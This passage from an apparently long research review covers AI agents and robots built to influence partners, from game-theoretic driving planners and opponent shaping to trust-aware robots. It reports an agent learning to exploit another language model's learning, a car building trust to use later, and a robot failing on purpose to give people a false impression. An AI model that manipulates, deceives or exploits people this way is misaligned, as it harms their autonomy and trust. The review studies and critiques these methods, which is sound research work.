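where $\lambda$ sets how much progress toward the destination counts. A car with this reward may inch forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver lets it through. The researchers found that probing drivers in this way gave significantly better estimates than watching them passively. The influence here is conditional in the sense used earlier, since the car tests the driver before deciding how hard to push.

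The assumption that makes all this computable also makes the planner overestimate how readily drivers will give way. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that it treats the driver as a pure follower who takes the car's future path as given and never tries to influence it. The driver would also have to see or predict the whole path in advance, which is unrealistic beyond a very short time. A real driver might speed up to close the gap and discourage the merge. A planner that rules this out predicts that people will give way whenever the alternative is a crash, and Fisac and colleagues warn that it can drive too aggressively as a result.

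Their solution uses two planners. One looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified model of the cars. At each step, it assumes the driver responds, with some randomness, to what the car is doing at that moment. The other plans the next half second in detail and uses the first planner's estimate of how good each resulting position will be. In a simulated overtaking scenario, the car comes up behind a slower driver and pressures them to move over. If they don't, it changes lanes and passes them. Sadigh, Sastry and Dragan helped develop both this method and the original, so the criticism is of how to model reactions rather than whether to plan through them.

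### Learning to influence from long-run reward

The nested planner needs a reward function for the partner. Xie and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn to influence its partner without one. The last section described how their encoder compresses the record of one meeting into an estimate of the strategy the partner will use in the next. Their full method, called LILI, also trains a policy that uses the estimate, and it repeats the following steps:

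1. The encoder takes the record of the last meeting, $\tau^{i-1}$, and predicts the partner's next strategy, $z^i$.
2. The agent plays meeting $i$ with a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z^i)$, which picks actions based on both the visible state and the predicted strategy.
3. The agent stores the new record and draws pairs of consecutive meetings from its memory.
4. It uses these pairs to improve the encoder's predictions and the policy's reward.

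The policy's objective adds up rewards over many meetings:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, z^i)\right]$$

$\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $H$ is the length of a meeting, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later meetings count a little less. The formula has no term that rewards influence, but the agent's behaviour in one meeting affects the partner's strategy in the next, which affects the reward. The agent will therefore accept a worse result now if it leads the partner to a more useful strategy later.

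Xie and colleagues tested whether influence comes from maximising the long-run sum of rewards by training a second version that differed only in maximising the reward of each meeting separately. In one simulation, the agent had to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved clockwise if the agent ended the meeting inside the circle and counterclockwise if it ended outside. The short-sighted version learned to predict the target's position and went straight to it. The full version learned to stop slightly short of the target or go slightly past it, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point. It missed the target slightly each time but travelled a much shorter distance, and it earned more reward overall.

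The air hockey results were similar. Against the short-sighted version, the striker spread its shots evenly over left, middle and right. The full version learned, without being told to, to steer the striker toward the left, where a block earned a bonus. The striker sent 41% of its shots there, and the blocker's average reward rose from 1.0 to 1.15 per shot. In the other simulations, all the partner's strategies were equally good for the agent, and both versions earned the same.

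The same objective can favour patience. In Xie and colleagues' example, a car earns reward for slowing traffic near construction. Sudden braking may work only once, so the better long-run policy is to win a driver's trust first, then slow that driver gradually when it matters. The car learns to build trust because it can use that trust later, though its behaviour may look like good judgement to a passenger.

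### Partners who respond in different ways

LILI learns the rule by which one partner changes strategy and assumes that this rule stays the same. People follow different rules, and the full version of LILI was too brittle to play against a person. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) dealt with both problems in *RILI* by training the agent with several simulated partners who responded to it in different ways. One partner could replace another between meetings without warning. RILI's encoder reads the last four meetings instead of one, because a single meeting may show the partner's current strategy but not how the partner will change it.

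To adapt to a new partner, the method keeps the policy fixed and retrains only the networks that model the partner. It takes between 10 and 80 varied examples of what the agent did with earlier partners and predicts how much reward each would earn with the new one. The agent then repeats the behavior with the highest predicted reward. This saves time because the agent already knows how to push a block across a table and only has to learn how the new partner will react.

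The researchers tested this with 18 people who built towers out of four coloured blocks. The robot slid each block some distance toward the person, who stacked them. Only the robot had a target tower, and nobody told the participants what it was. If a person builds from the bottom up and takes the nearest block first, the robot can get its target tower by placing the bottom block closest. If the person builds from the top down, the robot has to reverse the order.

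Each person built 35 towers, either with RILI or with an earlier method designed to keep the partner's strategy stable. RILI's reward converged to higher values, and the difference was clear over the last five towers (p < 0.001). The earlier method often left all four blocks about equally far away, so people built whatever they liked and the robot's placement had no useful effect. RILI spread the blocks out. It also worked with people who built from the ends inward, which none of its simulated training partners had done.

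The study showed a robot with a learned policy influencing real people, which LILI had not done. But the researchers had worried that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they told each participant which order to follow. The robot had to discover a response rule that the participants had agreed to use, and they had no preferred tower that it had to steer them away from. A person who wanted a particular tower could ignore how far away the blocks were. Thirty-five towers is also a short interaction, and influence can fade as people get used to a robot, a problem that Sagheb and colleagues' 2025 framework addresses.

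### Learning to influence people from recordings

RILI trains with simulated partners, so its designers have to guess how people will respond. Letting an agent experiment on people could be unsafe. Hong and colleagues avoided both problems by training an agent only on recordings of people playing Overcooked together, an approach called offline reinforcement learning.

For their first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 pairs of people playing the ordinary game for 1,200 time steps each. In five more recordings, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. The other player didn't know about the reward and couldn't make sense of their partner's behaviour, which produced many unusual situations. The researchers then rescored the recordings for tasks that nobody had been playing. In one kitchen, soups that the human partner delivered counted double, and in another,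 all-tomato soups counted double.

The plate on the counter came out of this data. The method learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and updates it using what happened next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The value of an action depends on the value of the state $s'$ it leads to, and that value can come from a different recording. Suppose that in one recording a player puts down a plate by mistake and earns nothing from it. In another, a player sees a plate close by, picks it up and delivers a soup worth 40 points ten steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the state with the plate near the player is now worth about 36 points, and the update passes this value back to the action of putting the plate down. Hong and colleagues call this stitching.

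The agent doesn't need a separate theory of why people pick up nearby plates, because their reactions are part of what tends to happen next in the recordings. Relying on recordings also carries a risk, since the agent can assign high values to actions for which it has little evidence. The researchers used conservative Q-learning, a version of the method that lowers the value of actions the recordings don't support.

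Ten people then played with the trained agents, in 30 games of 400 steps for each agent and kitchen. In both the ordinary game and the new tasks, the offline learner earned more than three other agents: one that imitated all the recordings, one that imitated only the ten best, and one that had trained in a simulator with a varied population of artificial partners. The imitators couldn't do much better than the people in the recordings, who had often coordinated poorly and had not been pursuing the goals of the new tasks.

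The second experiment produced the agent described earlier, which blocks the onions only when its partner is heading for them. Hong and colleagues collected 20 new recordings for each of two kitchens where the players can get in each other's way. They told one player that all-tomato soups earned double, and told the other only that they lacked some information. The informed players therefore tried various ways of redirecting their partners, which gave these recordings attempts at influence that the earlier ones lacked.

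The new agent had an encoder that turned the last four states into eight numbers describing the partner's current strategy. Hong and colleagues trained the encoder by having a second network predict the partner's next action from those numbers. They also discouraged the numbers from changing abruptly between steps. LILI treats a partner's strategy as fixed for a whole meeting, but this agent can detect a change halfway through a game and stop blocking.

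The same ten people played with this agent and four others. The agents that ignored the partner's recent behaviour did much worse than those that used it. An agent that received the same recent history but had no separate encoder came second to the one with an encoder. Hong and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a neural network to learn what the partner is doing and how to influence them as two separate problems. Their agent also did much better than a version of LILI they had adapted to learn from recordings.

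As evidence that the partners had changed, Hong and colleagues reported that teams earned far more in the last 100 steps of each game than in the first 100. But part of that increase could come from the initial delay while teams fill the pot and cook the first soup. The test with the scripted cook, described earlier, is better evidence that the agent's success depended on people changing.

These encouraging results come from a small group of people playing a game where everyone shares the score. Hong and colleagues leave open whether one agent could both invent a new way to influence someone and adjust it as the person changes.

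### Shaping how a partner learns

Another line of research, opponent shaping, deals with partners that are themselves learning programs. The agent chooses actions for their effect on how the partner will update its policy. Despite the name, opponent shaping also applies to partners that could cooperate.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in *LOQA* (2024), each player loses one point if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses three. Each player therefore does one point better by defecting, whatever the other does. When two ordinary learners play the game repeatedly, each treats the other as a fixed part of the environment, and both end up defecting.

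Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) changed this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, a method known as LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its reward $V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ for the partner's current policy parameters $\theta_2$. A LOLA agent improves its reward after the partner's next learning step:

$$\max_{\theta_1} V^1\big(\theta_1,\, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2\big), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V^2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

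The gradient $\nabla_{\theta_2} V^2$ is the direction in which the partner can most quickly raise its own reward, and $\eta$ sets how far the partner moves in that direction. Since the direction depends on $\theta_1$, the agent can change what its partner learns by changing its own policy.

In a simplified version, suppose the agent's probability of cooperating is higher by $r$ after a round in which the partner cooperated. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up one point and gets back an average of $2r$ points in the next round, so it will learn to cooperate more only if $r$ is above 0.5.

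For an ordinary learner that treats $c$ as fixed, average reward falls at a rate of $c$ as $r$ increases, so it learns to stop reciprocating. A LOLA agent also counts the effect of $r$ on the partner's next step. With $c = 0.2$, $r = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, that effect adds 0.3 to the rate at which the agent's reward changes with $r$. The rate goes from $-0.2$ to $0.1$, so the agent has a selfish reason to reciprocate.

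*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes how LOLA agents that play each other in the full game learn something close to tit-for-tat. They usually cooperate if the other player just cooperated and defect if it just defected. Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA in a tournament against other learning methods, and it earned the highest average reward.

LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner that isn't trying to shape anyone. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", because each LOLA agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. Fisac and colleagues make a similar criticism of the driver who only follows. LOLA also requires the partner's learning rule and looks only one learning step ahead.

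Later methods learn from experience how a partner's policy changes over many updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes two of them. M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to steer the partner's learning, and SHAPER combines the two networks. The paper then introduces ShapeLLM, which adapts the idea to language models.

Their players were copies of a small language model with two billion parameters, and each move was a single word or letter. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its policy after every episode to do better in the next. The shaper saw the latest moves and a running count of past outcomes, and updated only after the whole trial, based on its total reward. It could therefore learn that giving up reward in one episode would make its partner easier to exploit in a later one.

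The researchers tested it in games with different incentives. In matching pennies, one player wins when the coins match and the other wins when they don't. In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, but both lose badly if neither does. In the stag hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. The table gives the average reward per round.

| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
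|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper took almost all of the payoff. The partner could have earned at least 1 point a round by defecting, yet it kept cooperating and earned a tenth of that. The shaper first cut back its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. Partners that started out more inclined to defect needed a longer period of encouragement, but ended up almost as badly off. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past moves didn't produce the same result, so the extra information alone can't explain the exploitation.

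In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Without a shaper, 90% of runs settled on hunting hare, whereas with one they consistently settled on the stag. For the last row of the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned most when both players cooperated. The shaper's score of 5.88 reflects the new payoffs, but the partner's reward nearly tripled with its payoffs unchanged.

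These games had two players with two moves each, and the players couldn't talk. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, and they leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping other models or harder to shape. But they show that a language model can learn to exploit another model's learning process just by playing with it.

### When the agent wants something else

The obvious objection is that the same mathematics works for an agent whose reward differs from its partner's. The nested optimisation maximises $R_R$ and uses $R_H$ only to predict the person. A more accurate model of what the person wants therefore makes the car better at influencing them in whichever direction increases its own reward. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' results, the outcome for the partner depended heavily on the reward used in training. The same training method left one partner stuck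 at 0.10 points and helped another reach nearly 4.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) compares simulated cars that put different weights on inconvenience to others. A selfish car merges just in front of the human driver, who has to brake, while a courteous one leaves enough room for the driver to keep the same speed. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses the nested optimisation to fit more traffic on a road. Many drivers would welcome that, but the paper says that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly *manipulate*" what the human-driven car does.

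Supporters reply that an agent still influences its partner when its model leaves that influence out. A car that ignores other drivers' reactions can still make them brake, and its planner can't notice or avoid this. The courteous car, for example, has to predict that a small gap would force the driver to brake before it can decide to leave a larger one. Fisac and colleagues add that planning through reactions doesn't in itself make a car aggressive. Its designers can include other people's comfort and safety in the objective, or penalise the car for making others manoeuvre abruptly.

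This is a good argument that an agent can't avoid influencing people by not modelling them, but it is less convincing as a defence of rewarding influence. A car that ignores drivers' reactions will affect them haphazardly, sometimes helpfully and sometimes not. A planner that maximises reward through those reactions looks for the effects that increase its reward, so if the reward is mistaken, the car will push people toward the wrong behaviour. For this reason, Dragan argues that robots should stay uncertain about what people want rather than take their objectives as given. Hong and colleagues also call proper uncertainty a crucial next step for their agents.

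Choosing a generous objective isn't straightforward either. Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. This changed the equilibrium so that the shaper cooperates and its partner defects, because cooperating increases the shaper's reward whatever its partner does, and the partner gets a higher payoff by defecting against a cooperator.

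The reply is also compatible with an agent that predicts its effect on people but gets no reward for exploiting it. Researchers who want to remove the incentive to influence people propose this kind of agent.

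## The view that an agent should steer only a partner who seems willing to adapt

A robot that helps someone handle objects may detect a problem the person has missed, such as an unstable grasp or a heavy item about to be stacked on a fragile one. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, object that assistance software usually treats the user's choice of goal as correct and helps them reach it. A robot that always insisted on the better plan would avoid such mistakes, but users could lose trust in it and may then stop using it. As a compromise, they propose that the robot guide users who are willing to change course and otherwise comply with the user's choice.

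The robot still maximises its own reward, as Sadigh and colleagues' car does. Nikolaidis and colleagues defend this by arguing that a robot with better information can do more for the team than follow the person's preference. Unlike the car, their robot estimates how readily this particular person gives way, and it usually incurs a penalty for disagreeing with them.

### A model of how people give way

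Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, developed the approach for a task in which a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. The pair can turn the table so that the robot faces toward or away from the door. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensor can then detect the exit, but the person may not know this.

The researchers' bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that the person is always following one of a few plans, such as turning the table clockwise. The person remembers only the last $k$ steps and works out from them which plan the robot has mostly been following. If it differs from their own, they switch to it with probability $\alpha$:

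$$P(m_H' \mid \alpha, m_H, m_R) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } m_H' = m_R \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if } m_H' = m_H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m_H$ is the person's current plan, $m_R$ is the plan they attribute to the robot, and $m_H'$ is the plan they follow next. The probability $\alpha$ is the person's adaptability, which ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to $m_R$ to 1 for someone who switches at once.

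The short memory reflects the idea that people don't have time to reason through a whole interaction while carrying a table. It also keeps the computation manageable, since the number of situations the robot has to plan for grows exponentially with $k$. But a memory of one step was too short. In a pilot study with 30 people, the person and the robot sometimes adopted each other's plans at the same moment, and the person then went back to their original plan. Because the robot had been following that plan one step earlier, it mistook this for copying and judged the person adaptable. This happened in 23% of cases, so the main study used three steps.

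### When holding out is worthwhile

In the joystick task described earlier, the robot doesn't know which of the two bottles the person wants or how adaptable they are, so it keeps a joint belief over both. After each joystick input, it updates the belief as follows:

$$b'(\alpha, m_H') \;\propto\; P(a_H \mid m_H', x') \sum_{m_H} P(m_H' \mid m_H, \alpha, x, a_R)\, b(\alpha, m_H)$$

Here $x$ covers the arm's position and recent moves, $a_R$ is the robot's latest move, $x'$ is the situation after that move, and $a_H$ is the person's next joystick input. For each possible level of adaptability, the sum predicts which bottle the person will want after seeing the robot move. The factor in front of the sum compares that prediction with $a_H$.

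The robot needs the joint belief because the same input can mean different things. Suppose the arm moves right and the person then pushes the joystick to the right. If they had wanted the left bottle, they have shown that they are adaptable. If they had wanted the right bottle all along, the push is no evidence of whether they are adaptable. A joystick input can also be a slip, so the robot doesn't treat a single push as proof of their goal or their adaptability.

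In the table task, the robot has a practical reason to comply with a stubborn partner. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move, and the robot earns nothing until it does. In the joystick task, the person can't block the robot, because only the robot moves the arm. The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other. If its reward depended only on reaching the better bottle, it would ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract 0.32 points for each step on which the robot follows a different plan from the person's.

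The robot scales this penalty by how likely the person is to think the robot is heading for the other bottle. If a step straight ahead fits both bottles equally well, the penalty is only 0.16, so moving forward is a low-penalty way to begin while the robot finds out what the person will do.

These numbers give a rough estimate of when guiding a person is worthwhile, if we ignore discounting, the end of the task and the value of testing the person to inform later decisions. If the person switches with probability $\alpha$ at each step, the robot has to persist for $1/\alpha$ steps on average. It loses $0.32/\alpha$ points by persisting and gains 1, so guiding is worthwhile when $\alpha$ is above 0.32.

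The robot starts by treating five values of $\alpha$ as equally likely: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so it tries to guide the person. The probability of a refusal is $1-\alpha$, so one refusal gives the five values relative weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The mean drops to 0.25. Holding out for another step would now lose the robot 0.32 points in exchange for a 25% chance of gaining 1 point, so it should give in. If the person had switched instead, the mean would have risen to 0.75, and the robot would have good reason to guide them again in the next round.

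A larger advantage makes the robot more persistent. If the better bottle were worth 5 extra points instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 0.064. A robot with the same starting belief would then give in only after the fifth refusal.

The full planner also accounts for how close the arm is to each bottle, so it can override a stubborn person. Nikolaidis and colleagues simulated users who never adapt ($\alpha = 0$), some of whom began by moving straight ahead. By the time the robot had inferred that these users wouldn't adapt, the arm was close to the better bottle, and the robot kept going. With two steps left, disagreeing all the way loses at most 0.64 points, less than the one point the robot gains by reaching the better bottle. A person carrying a table with the robot could have prevented this by refusing to turn the table.

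How often the robot complies also depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In simulations by Nikolaidis and colleagues, a robot with a penalty below 0.32 always ignored the user, while one with a penalty of about 0.45 or more nearly always complied. The value they used in their experiment was at the edge of this range. The task doesn't determine the right penalty, so the designers decide how much weight to give a person's objection. The researchers suggest varying the penalty across the task or modelling trust directly.

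### The table and bottle experiments

The table study compared three robots. Its 69 participants took part online, clicking buttons and watching videos of the result. One robot always turned the table toward its own goal, and another estimated each person's adaptability. The third used cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so the robot can learn the person's preference. Nikolaidis and colleagues encouraged people to choose the worse plan by telling them that the table was already turned slightly that way. They excluded anyone who preferred the robot's plan from the start.

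Of the people who worked with the adaptive robot, 57% ended up following its plan, compared with 26% after cross-training. Everyone adapted to the robot that always insisted, because they couldn't finish otherwise. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the insistent one, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and satisfaction didn't differ significantly. Some people who worked with the insistent robot and didn't want to adapt called it "stubborn" or incapable of adapting to their efforts.

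The researchers also tested whether people rated the adaptive robot more than half a point worse than the cross-trained one on a five-point scale. They ruled this out for trustworthiness and the quality of collaboration, which is better evidence that guiding people did little damage than failing to find a difference would have been.

The bottle experiment used a real robot arm and 51 people from the local community. Nikolaidis and colleagues asked each person which bottle they wanted to pick up first, then made the other one the robot's goal. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots:

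- With the robot that only followed, 2 of 17 people changed goals at any point.
- With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people guided the arm to the robot's bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so at least once.
- The remaining 18 people had a robot that always went to its own bottle, whatever they did with the joystick.

Only one of the people who changed goals with the adaptive robot gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour, and few people changed goals in the group whose robot only followed. Together, these results are good evidence that the adaptive robot caused people to switch.

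The evidence that switching helped is much weaker. The "optimal" bottle was the one the participant hadn't chosen. This represented situations such as the chosen bottle being too heavy, but neither of the real bottles was actually better. The team scored 11 points if the arm reached the "optimal" bottle and 10 if it reached the other, so a higher score meant only that more trials had ended at the "optimal" one. The participants also had little reason to care which bottle came first, and someone reaching for their own medicine might have been harder to guide.

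People rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than their trust in the robot that always insisted (p = 0.010). The robot that only followed had the highest trust rating, but it was not significantly higher than the adaptive robot's. With only 16 and 17 people in the groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

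Surprise could also explain some of the difference in trust in the comparison with the insistent robot. The researchers told people in the other two groups that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they don't report giving this warning to the people whose robot ignored them throughout.

### Planning with trust as a hidden state

Complying with someone might make them easier to guide later. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, tested this by having 43 people carry the table four times. After the second time, the researchers reset the robot's estimate of each person's adaptability so that it would try to guide everyone again.

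People who had refused to adapt trusted the robot more after it gave way to them, but only 13% of them switched to its plan in the second half. Their confidence in their own ability had also risen, and the researchers think these participants saw no reason to change a plan that had just worked. Everyone who had adapted in the first half kept following the robot's plan.

Trust can still affect other decisions, such as whether to let a robot do something risky. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As the robot reaches for each object, the person can let it continue or move the object themselves. If the person moves it, the team scores nothing. If the robot succeeds, the team gains 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass.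 The team loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass, but none if it drops a bottle.

The robot treats the person's trust as a hidden number $\theta$ from 1 to 7. Trust changes with each outcome $e$, such as a successful attempt at the can:

$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(c_e\,\theta_t + d_e,\; \sigma_e\big)$$

The coefficients $c_e$ and $d_e$ set how that outcome shifts trust on average, and $\sigma_e$ sets how much the result varies. Chen and colleagues estimated them from the responses of 222 people who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and the people who had trusted it most lost the most trust after a failure.

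A second equation connects trust to what the person does:

$$P(\text{let the robot continue}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(p\,r^{S} + (1-p)\,r^{F}\right)}}$$

Here $r^S$ and $r^F$ are the points for success and failure, and $p$ is the person's confidence that the robot will succeed with this object, which depends on their trust. Someone who is 70% confident about every object would let the robot take a bottle 67% of the time but the glass only 35% of the time. At 90% confidence, they would let it take the bottle 71% of the time and the glass 86% of the time, so building trust matters most for the glass.

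A robot that plans with this model starts with the bottles, where people are least likely to step in, and leaves the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and went for the glass first because it was worth the most. They tested both robots with 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory. The trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both experiments. In the laboratory, people stepped in 71% less often when the trust-aware robot reached for the glass, and never when it reached for the can.

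These results show that the order helped, but it is less clear whether trust explains why. People's average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots. The researchers suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so a robot that began with the glass gained a lot of trust whenever people let it succeed. The model with trust also fit people's choices only slightly better than one without it, even though it had more parameters.

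Both robots always succeeded in those experiments. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that failed with the glass 90% of the time and could fail on purpose with other objects. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would intervene. If the person didn't, the robot inferred that they trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles. The person was then likely to intervene when the robot reached for the glass, which it would probably have broken. The team did better with this robot than with one designed to maximise trust, averaging −1.36 points against −1.65.

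This corrects a dangerous belief by giving the person a false impression. The person watches the robot pretend to struggle with bottles and learns, correctly, that it can't be relied on with the glass. Chen and colleagues chose this method because their robot arm couldn't speak. Even so, the example shows that a robot can steer people for their team's benefit without being honest with them, and that lower trust is sometimes better.

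*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the same idea to robot motion planning. Its planner treats the person's trust as a hidden variable that affects whether the person takes over.

### Leading until the person has had enough

The bounded-memory model assumes that a person's adaptability stays fixed throughout the task. But someone might go along with a robot for a while and then lose patience. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, model this for a person and a robot carrying an object through gaps between obstacles. The person's stubbornness at step $k$ is

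$$\phi(k) = \phi(0)\, e^{g(k)/\eta}$$

where $g(k)$ is accumulated discomfort and $\eta$ is the person's tolerance. Discomfort grows at each step by the probability that the team is moving against the person's preference. The robot leads while $\phi$ is at most 1, giving the person's preferences more weight as $\phi$ rises. After that, it follows the person for the rest of the task.

To estimate tolerance, Mahmud and colleagues showed 20 people videos of a robot leading the way and asked when they would stop following. They then simulated people with tolerances of 5, 10.5 and 15. For a given starting stubbornness, someone with a tolerance of 15 has to put up with three times as much discomfort as someone with a tolerance of 5 before the robot gives way.

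In one simulated course, the robot and the person initially preferred different gaps. With the least tolerant person, the robot yielded early and the team took the person's route. With the two more tolerant people, it yielded at steps 42 and 66. By then, the team was so far along that the model predicted the person would prefer the robot's route, so the choice had effectively been made before the robot handed over control.

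The robot's average penalty for distance and collision risk on this course was 2,280 when it always followed the person. When it used the method instead, the penalty was 2,214 with the least tolerant person and 1,767 with the other two. As in the bottle experiment, these figures measure success by the robot's own objective. Mahmud and colleagues have not yet tested the method with a person and a robot physically carrying something, where people may lose patience sooner than they do while watching a video.

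Some recent work steers people without first estimating their willingness to adapt. In a handover experiment, *Visual Proactivity* (2026) found that visual cues without speech led people to go along with the robot's intended actions. The paper leaves it to future work to adjust the robot's behaviour to individual preferences.

### Who gets their way

When a robot gives way to people who refuse to adapt, it gives them a reason to keep refusing. Nikolaidis and colleagues saw signs of this when 58 people first carried the table with the adaptive robot and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Each person chose a side, and the robot started on a course that conflicted with that choice. Of those who had refused to adapt with the table, 79% also refused in the hallway. Some explained that they had learned what to expect, and one wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

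Half of the people who adapted to the robot in the table task adapted again in the hallway task, so adapting once was a poor predictor of adapting again. Behaviour in the first task explained only about 12% of the variation in the second, and some people refused to adapt simply because they thought one should walk on the right. Still, the comments show that a robot's compliance can lower a person's adaptability. A robot that treats adaptability $\alpha$ as fixed won't account for this effect when deciding whether to give way.

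The rule also leads an agent to put the most pressure on the people who resist least. In the repeated table task, people were more likely to adapt if they began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves, but their plans are not necessarily the ones that most need correcting. Language models can also learn to identify vulnerable users, a problem covered in a later section.

People may give way for reasons unrelated to the merits of the plan. Some adaptable participants in the table study wrongly guessed that there was no room to turn the other way or that the robot couldn't move backwards. They accepted the better plan because of a mistake that the robot could not detect, since its model records only that they switched.

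Refusals create a similar problem. The robot treats them as evidence about the person's adaptability, never as evidence that its plan is wrong, because its designers have specified which goal is best. Suppose instead that it assigned an 80% probability to its bottle being better by a point and a 20% probability to its being worse by a point. The expected gain from guiding someone would fall from 1 to 0.6, and the threshold would rise from 0.32 to 0.53. A robot that began with a mean $\alpha$ of 0.5 would then have no reason to guide the person, apart from what it might learn. If a refusal also lowered the probability the robot assigned to its plan being right, it would give in sooner to people who had information it lacked.

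Defenders of the rule can reply that refusing to adapt also delays the person. While the person and the robot disagree about the table, neither gets closer to the door, so people have a reason to hold out mainly when they care about the outcome. If so, persistence indicates how much a choice matters to someone, and it is reasonable for the robot to comply. A person who exploits the rule gets only the plan they already wanted, which does serious harm only if that plan is much worse than the robot's. In that case, the larger difference in reward makes the robot hold out longer.

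The alternatives also have drawbacks. A robot that always follows can't help people who would gladly have accepted a better plan, and one that always insists overrides everyone. The adaptive robot at least lets most people get what they want by repeating their choice.

This view answers the worry about stubborn people well, but it does less for compliant people. Even if persistence shows that someone cares, a person who lacks confidence may give up a choice that mattered to them after a single push from the robot. To find out whether the choice mattered, the robot would need to ask them, or explain why it prefers the other bottle and see whether they agree, but the arm in the bottle experiment could do neither.

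## The view that influence should work by exchanging information

Supporters of this view think an agent should influence a partner by telling or showing them something useful, and then let them decide what to do. The information might be the agent's plans, a fact about the world, or an option the partner has missed. Ying and colleagues' assistant does this when it tells someone that the glass is in the cabinet.

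The main argument is that the partner may know things the agent doesn't. Suppose again that a robot sees an 80% chance that its bottle is one point better than the person's and a 20% chance that it is one point worse. If the robot guides a compliant person to its bottle, it gains 0.6 points on average. If it explains its reason instead, and the person can tell whether the reason is sound, they will switch only when switching helps. The average gain then rises to 0.8. The person can also refuse for reasons that the score leaves out. But someone who misunderstands the explanation may do worse than someone who just follows the robot.

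An agent can inform people without speaking. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes planning to change the world from planning to change what an observer believes. A father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes does both. He wants the shoes tied, but he also slows down and exaggerates the important steps so that she can learn them.

### Motion that reveals the robot's goal

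When two objects stand close together and a robot reaches straight for one of them, a person watching can't tell which one it is reaching for until late in the movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what people expect when they already know the goal, and legible if people who don't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

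Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain how to plan legible motion. They assume that the observer uses inverse planning and expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. Let $V_G(q)$ be the lowest possible cost of getting from position $q$ to goal $G$. If the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer's probability for each goal is

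$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \;\propto\; \exp\big(V_G(S) - V_G(Q)\big)\, P(G)$$

where $\xi_{S \to Q}$ is the path so far and $P(G)$ is the probability of the goal before the movement began. A goal becomes more probable the closer the movement has brought the hand to it, compared with the other goals. The robot then looks for the path with the highest legibility score, which averages the probability of its true goal $G^{*}$ over the whole movement:

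$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^{*} \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger near the start, so the robot scores best by revealing its goal early.

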